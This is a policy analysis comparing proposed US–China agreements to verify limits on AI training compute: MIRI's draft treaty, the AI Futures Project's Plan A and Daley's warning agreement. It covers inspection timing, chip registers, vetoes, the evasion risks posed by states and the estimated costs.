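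Operators do not have to report runs below 10^22 FLOP. An operator could therefore split a forbidden run into about a hundred permitted ones and finish them all in three hours, unless the treaty counted successive runs on the same model together.

Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together over a network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

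Governments would have 120 days to find these groups, move them to declared sites and submit a register of the chips, including their locations, serial numbers and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff. Chips reported as broken would count as working until the staff certified their destruction, so an operator could not remove good chips from the register by calling them faulty.

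The register covers hardware, so it would show new cables between racks but not a change of software. The draft relies on permission before training to control changes of use. The government would submit the code, the data and the expected compute for any run above 10^22 FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would check that the code used only methods from an approved list, and both would have to consent in writing. The draft has no procedure for converting a whole site like the one that existed for chemical weapons plants. The treaty might not need one because inspectors would always be present, though a certified conversion would give them less to watch.

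The draft sets no number of routine visits, because governments would accept continuous verification at every declared site. The technical body would choose the methods from a list that includes resident inspectors, cameras, power meters and reruns of recorded work. Military and intelligence sites could have more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. Russia made the same complaint about the IAEA's plans for each state.

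The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any site within 12 hours. In that time, 100,000 H100s can do more than four times the forbidden amount of computation. A team that flew in after an alarm would usually arrive too late, so large sites would need resident inspectors or an automatic way to stop the chips.

If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This makes clear what happens when checks are inconclusive, and switched-off chips are much easier to verify than running ones. But it could be very expensive at first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and they think fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two. Unless external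 devices or inspectors could provide enough assurance in the meantime, some data centres might stay switched off for years.

### When Washington and Beijing disagree

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body. Read literally, these rules have very different effects depending on what the two governments disagree about:

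| Decision | Result if one of them objects |
|---|---|
| Approving a training run above 10^22 FLOP | The run does not start |
| Sending a challenge inspection | Nobody inspects the site |
| Switching off chips that inspectors cannot verify | The chips may stay on |
| Keeping an emergency change to a training limit | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Amending the treaty | The old text stays in force |

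Disagreement clearly favours caution only in the case of a training run. Under the challenge procedure, a host must open a suspected site within 24 hours, compared with about five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and can face up to 20 such inspections a year. However, an accused superpower could vote against the visit, which the chemical convention does not allow. The MIRI draft also requires the accused country to approve the inspectors.

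In a dispute, a government must acknowledge a question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer. But in five days 100,000 H100s could perform 43 times the forbidden total of computation, and the article on disputes does not require the operator to pause.

The draft also allows a country with credible evidence of a forbidden project to act alone. Its earlier options include sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres as a last resort. In an emergency, the country could skip the earlier steps. A large site can finish a forbidden run in hours, so almost any serious suspicion could look like an emergency.

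Halting training at the host's declared sites, the earlier remedy for blocked visits, would be safer here too. A false accusation could then harm the host, so the accuser might have to halt its own training as well.

The draft also makes leaving the treaty difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. A government that had decided to break the treaty would probably ignore this duty. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

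### Plan A allows training under a moving limit

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, also starts with an agreement between the United States and China, but it would let both countries keep training better models. The project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, in which each country takes the time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

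Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes how the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side could send auditors to the other's whitesites to check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. The equipment would show both governments what the chips were doing. The blogger doesn't say how often auditors would visit. The interval would presumably depend on how long an operator needed to defeat the equipment without setting off an alarm.

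Under Plan A, a change of use would not in itself be a violation. Companies could train models in monitored data centres up to a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same time. A capability ceiling is closer to what people care about than a FLOP limit, but harder to inspect. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they chose FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Inspectors under Plan A could therefore confirm that a run matched its declaration and still not know whether the finished model would exceed the ceiling.

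The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, an invented number, and hides the remaining 1.5%. Those 150,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two hours and one of 10^26 in eight days, so the hidden site could exceed MIRI's limits almost at once. Plan A would remain effective for longer. The project calculates that a secret programme of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage over the open programmes.

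That calculation depends on how quickly training methods improve. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that researchers could discover a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and that the plan does too little to stop them from sharing it. Another participant replied that the plan makes significant attempts to slow such progress. The first reader wanted Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. A third participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough and could use it secretly. Inspectors with that much access could spread the knowledge that makes small hidden sites dangerous.

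The plan also depends on equipment that nobody has finished. Astral Codex Ten says it could be ready in one or two years, though the blogger discloses having recommended grants to organisations building it. Harack and colleagues earlier estimated five years. Five years seems a better basis for a schedule, because a treaty that relied on unfinished equipment would have to fall back on resident inspectors or switched-off chips.

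### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues' 2025 proposal focuses on how to gather evidence of compliance and leaves governments to choose the rules. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security functions inside the chips, another uses network taps, and a third uses sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Any fully working layer could verify compliance without the others, so a state trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

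If each of six independent layers missed a violation 30% of the time, all six would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. But a government that expelled the inspectors, cut the sensor cables and threatened the engineers could disable several layers at once. If only three of the six still worked independently, the chance of missing the violation would rise to 2.7%. Each layer also adds false alarms. If each of the six raised a false alarm in 1% of months, each site would have at least one in about 6% of months.

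Harack and colleagues also point out that negative claims are harder to verify than positive ones. An operator can prove that it trained a model by producing the model, but to prove that it trained nothing else, it has to account for nearly every chip-hour. Inspectors may therefore find no violation without being able to rule one out, and an agreement needs a rule for such cases.

They also conclude that research and government policy can make verification cheaper and more secure before there is a treaty. For example, building space for taps and sealed equipment into new data centres is much easier than adding it to a working site. Neither their components nor the six layers amount to an inspection schedule, because governments would still have to decide how often to read each instrument and how soon a person must check an anomaly.

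### An agreement that only gives warning

In August 2026, Daley described a more modest agreement in War on the Rocks. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation, and could then carry it out under monitoring. An undeclared run of that size would violate the agreement.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare narrow reports from those records with chip inventories and other monitoring. It would request managed access to a site when it found evidence of a possible violation, rather than on a fixed schedule. The two governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

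Late detection would do less damage here than under a ban. If the secretariat discovered an undeclared run a week after it started, the other country would have lost a week of warning, but it could still prepare before the model was widely used. Reading records every week might therefore be enough for a large run, if the records were reliable. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, discovering a run a week after it started would usually mean discovering it days after the forbidden model was finished.

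The weakness is that a country may not want to give warning. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side is sure that a lead in AI would last. A country that expected to gain a lasting monopoly would have little reason to tell its rival when it was about to train the decisive model.

Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. More access gives more assurance, but it also reveals more about the host. Even a series of simple totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Better AI would help inspectors find forbidden training, but also help them work out secrets from the same data. A government could store today's reports and analyse them with far better systems in a few years. If the host responds by sharing less, more uncertainty remains, and political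 opponents in the other country can use that uncertainty to demand further access.

Frequent checks add to spending on salaries and equipment, and they can also expose how a company works. A yearly total of chip-hours reveals little, but hourly readings from every rack might show when the company tests a new method and when the test fails. Inspectors who need frequent readings should therefore collect as little as possible in each one.

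Daley uses "filterability" to mean the requirement that the system separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A closed facility that releases only "match" or "no match" after a rerun comes close to meeting this requirement. Daley considers it still a conjecture that such filtering could withstand a hostile state.

### The three agreements side by side

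| Question | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Daley's warning agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | Training above 10^24 FLOP, further training above 10^23, and some research | Models above a shared ceiling that rises over time | Large training runs that nobody declared |
| What must governments declare? | Chips within 120 days, updates every 90 days, and runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance | Nearly all chips | Large runs in advance |
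| Who checks, and when? | Inspectors and instruments, continuously | Instruments continuously, with auditors from the other side | A joint secretariat reads reports and visits on suspicion |
| How does a site switch to training? | Both countries' inspectors approve the run | Training takes place in monitored sites, under the ceiling | The operator declares a large run first |
| Who can change the rules? | The technical body, subject to a veto by either country | The two governments together | Not specified in the outline |
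| What if checks are inconclusive? | Chips are switched off, unless a country vetoes this | The governments negotiate | Managed access, with consequences for a breach agreed in advance |

MIRI's draft is the only one of the three with enough numbers to test against a real site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, its limits are so low that continuous inspection works only with an automatic stop. A warning agreement would be much easier to inspect, but it would not prevent a declared run, however dangerous. It suits governments that mainly fear surprise, but would be a first step at best for those that fear the finished model.

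### Objections to the politics of Plan A

The critic who objected to Plan A's missing decision procedures also doubts that its final threat would work. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a stalemate in which either country could destroy the other's computing capacity if it accepted the loss of its own. Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal because radar can detect missiles, but the signal for AI might be a panel of experts who disagree about whether a new method is dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips might also use the threat for other purposes. The reply on behalf of the AI Futures Project invited the critic to suggest a better structure and offered to adopt it if it worked.

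The critic is also unsure that China would accept such intrusive inspections. The critic estimates that American models are about eight months ahead, but thinks the lead could shrink, might not be decisive, or might not worry Beijing even if it were. The reply conceded that if China caught up or did not see the danger, the argument that it would want a deal would be much weaker. It added that the United States would then have more reason to want one, since the country that is falling behind usually gains more from an agreement. Daley's condition, that the best time to negotiate is when neither government is confident of winning, seems to cover both cases.

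In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the claim that the plan needs no trust. Monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or its relative power change. Both sides would also have to trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Friedman is right that "trustless" is an exaggeration, but the objection is weaker against inspections themselves. The INF Treaty had many of the same weaknesses, and its inspections still ran for the full 13 years.

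The critic also raises a privacy problem, warning that taps giving governments physical access to AI traffic would make it technically easy to read what people ask their AI systems. The critic says that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would carry a guarantee that operators keep no record of users' requests. The reply was that the plan would still work if this protected share were much larger. A larger share would leave inspectors fewer stored records to rerun, so they would need to rely more on traffic caps or power readings.

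### What inspections would cost

Published cost estimates cover the equipment better than anything else. In their summary of an interview about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox say the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars in total, and each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more. Cankaya estimates that taps on a site's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost. Taps between the machines inside would have to handle far more data, and he expects that operators would need to introduce them in stages.

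The rough calculation below compares these figures with the other costs for the site with 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the site's chips would cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, each day of use costs the operator about $2.1 million. The calculation leaves out buildings, power and lost profit, and the salary is an assumption.

| Item | Rough cost at this site |
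|---|---|
| Taps on outside connections | Up to about $300,000, once |
| Plan A's equipment, at 0.1–1% | $3–31 million, once |
| Two resident inspectors on duty at all hours (11 people at $300,000 each) | $3.3 million a year |
| Memory wipes that take up 3% of working time | $23 million a year |
| A ban on mixed use that leaves 14% of chip time idle | $109 million a year |
| Switching off the whole site | $2.1 million a day |

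The 14% comes from ByteDance's simulation, so another operator might lose much more or much less. Still, switching off this site for two days would cost more than paying resident inspectors for a year. An agreement that saved money on inspectors but took a week longer to resolve each false alarm would leave the operator worse off.

This also affects which methods an operator would prefer. An operator might resist a permanent foreign presence at first, but accept one if resident inspectors could clear an anomaly in an hour and the hall didn't have to close until a team arrived. Reruns of recorded work use little computing capacity by comparison, because in the earlier example ten servers out of 12,500 could check six months of records in a few days.

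Other costs are much harder to estimate. MIRI's articles require the council's members to pay for the treaty's staff, but specify neither a budget nor a number of inspectors. Nobody can reliably price a stolen training method, or the useful models that a ban prevents. Governments would also have to pay to search for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Under a treaty with a threshold of 16, governments might therefore spend more on finding the smallest clusters than on inspecting the largest.

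### A possible start for the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. The dialogue does not commit either country to admit inspectors, so its value for inspections depends on whether it leads to practical work, such as a joint test of a network tap.

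Under the staged plan attached to MIRI's draft, the two governments would begin with limited declarations of chips and research on verification. Later, they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacity of data centres, and notify each other before major training runs. Before the full treaty took effect, they would also test ways to verify how chips are used.

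Prior notice of major runs is also the core of Daley's agreement, so governments that disagree about a ban could still start with the same step. Annual reports would be far too slow to reveal a change of use, but they would give both sides a list of sites where they could test the equipment, and time to learn how often it raises false alarms before a treaty depends on it.
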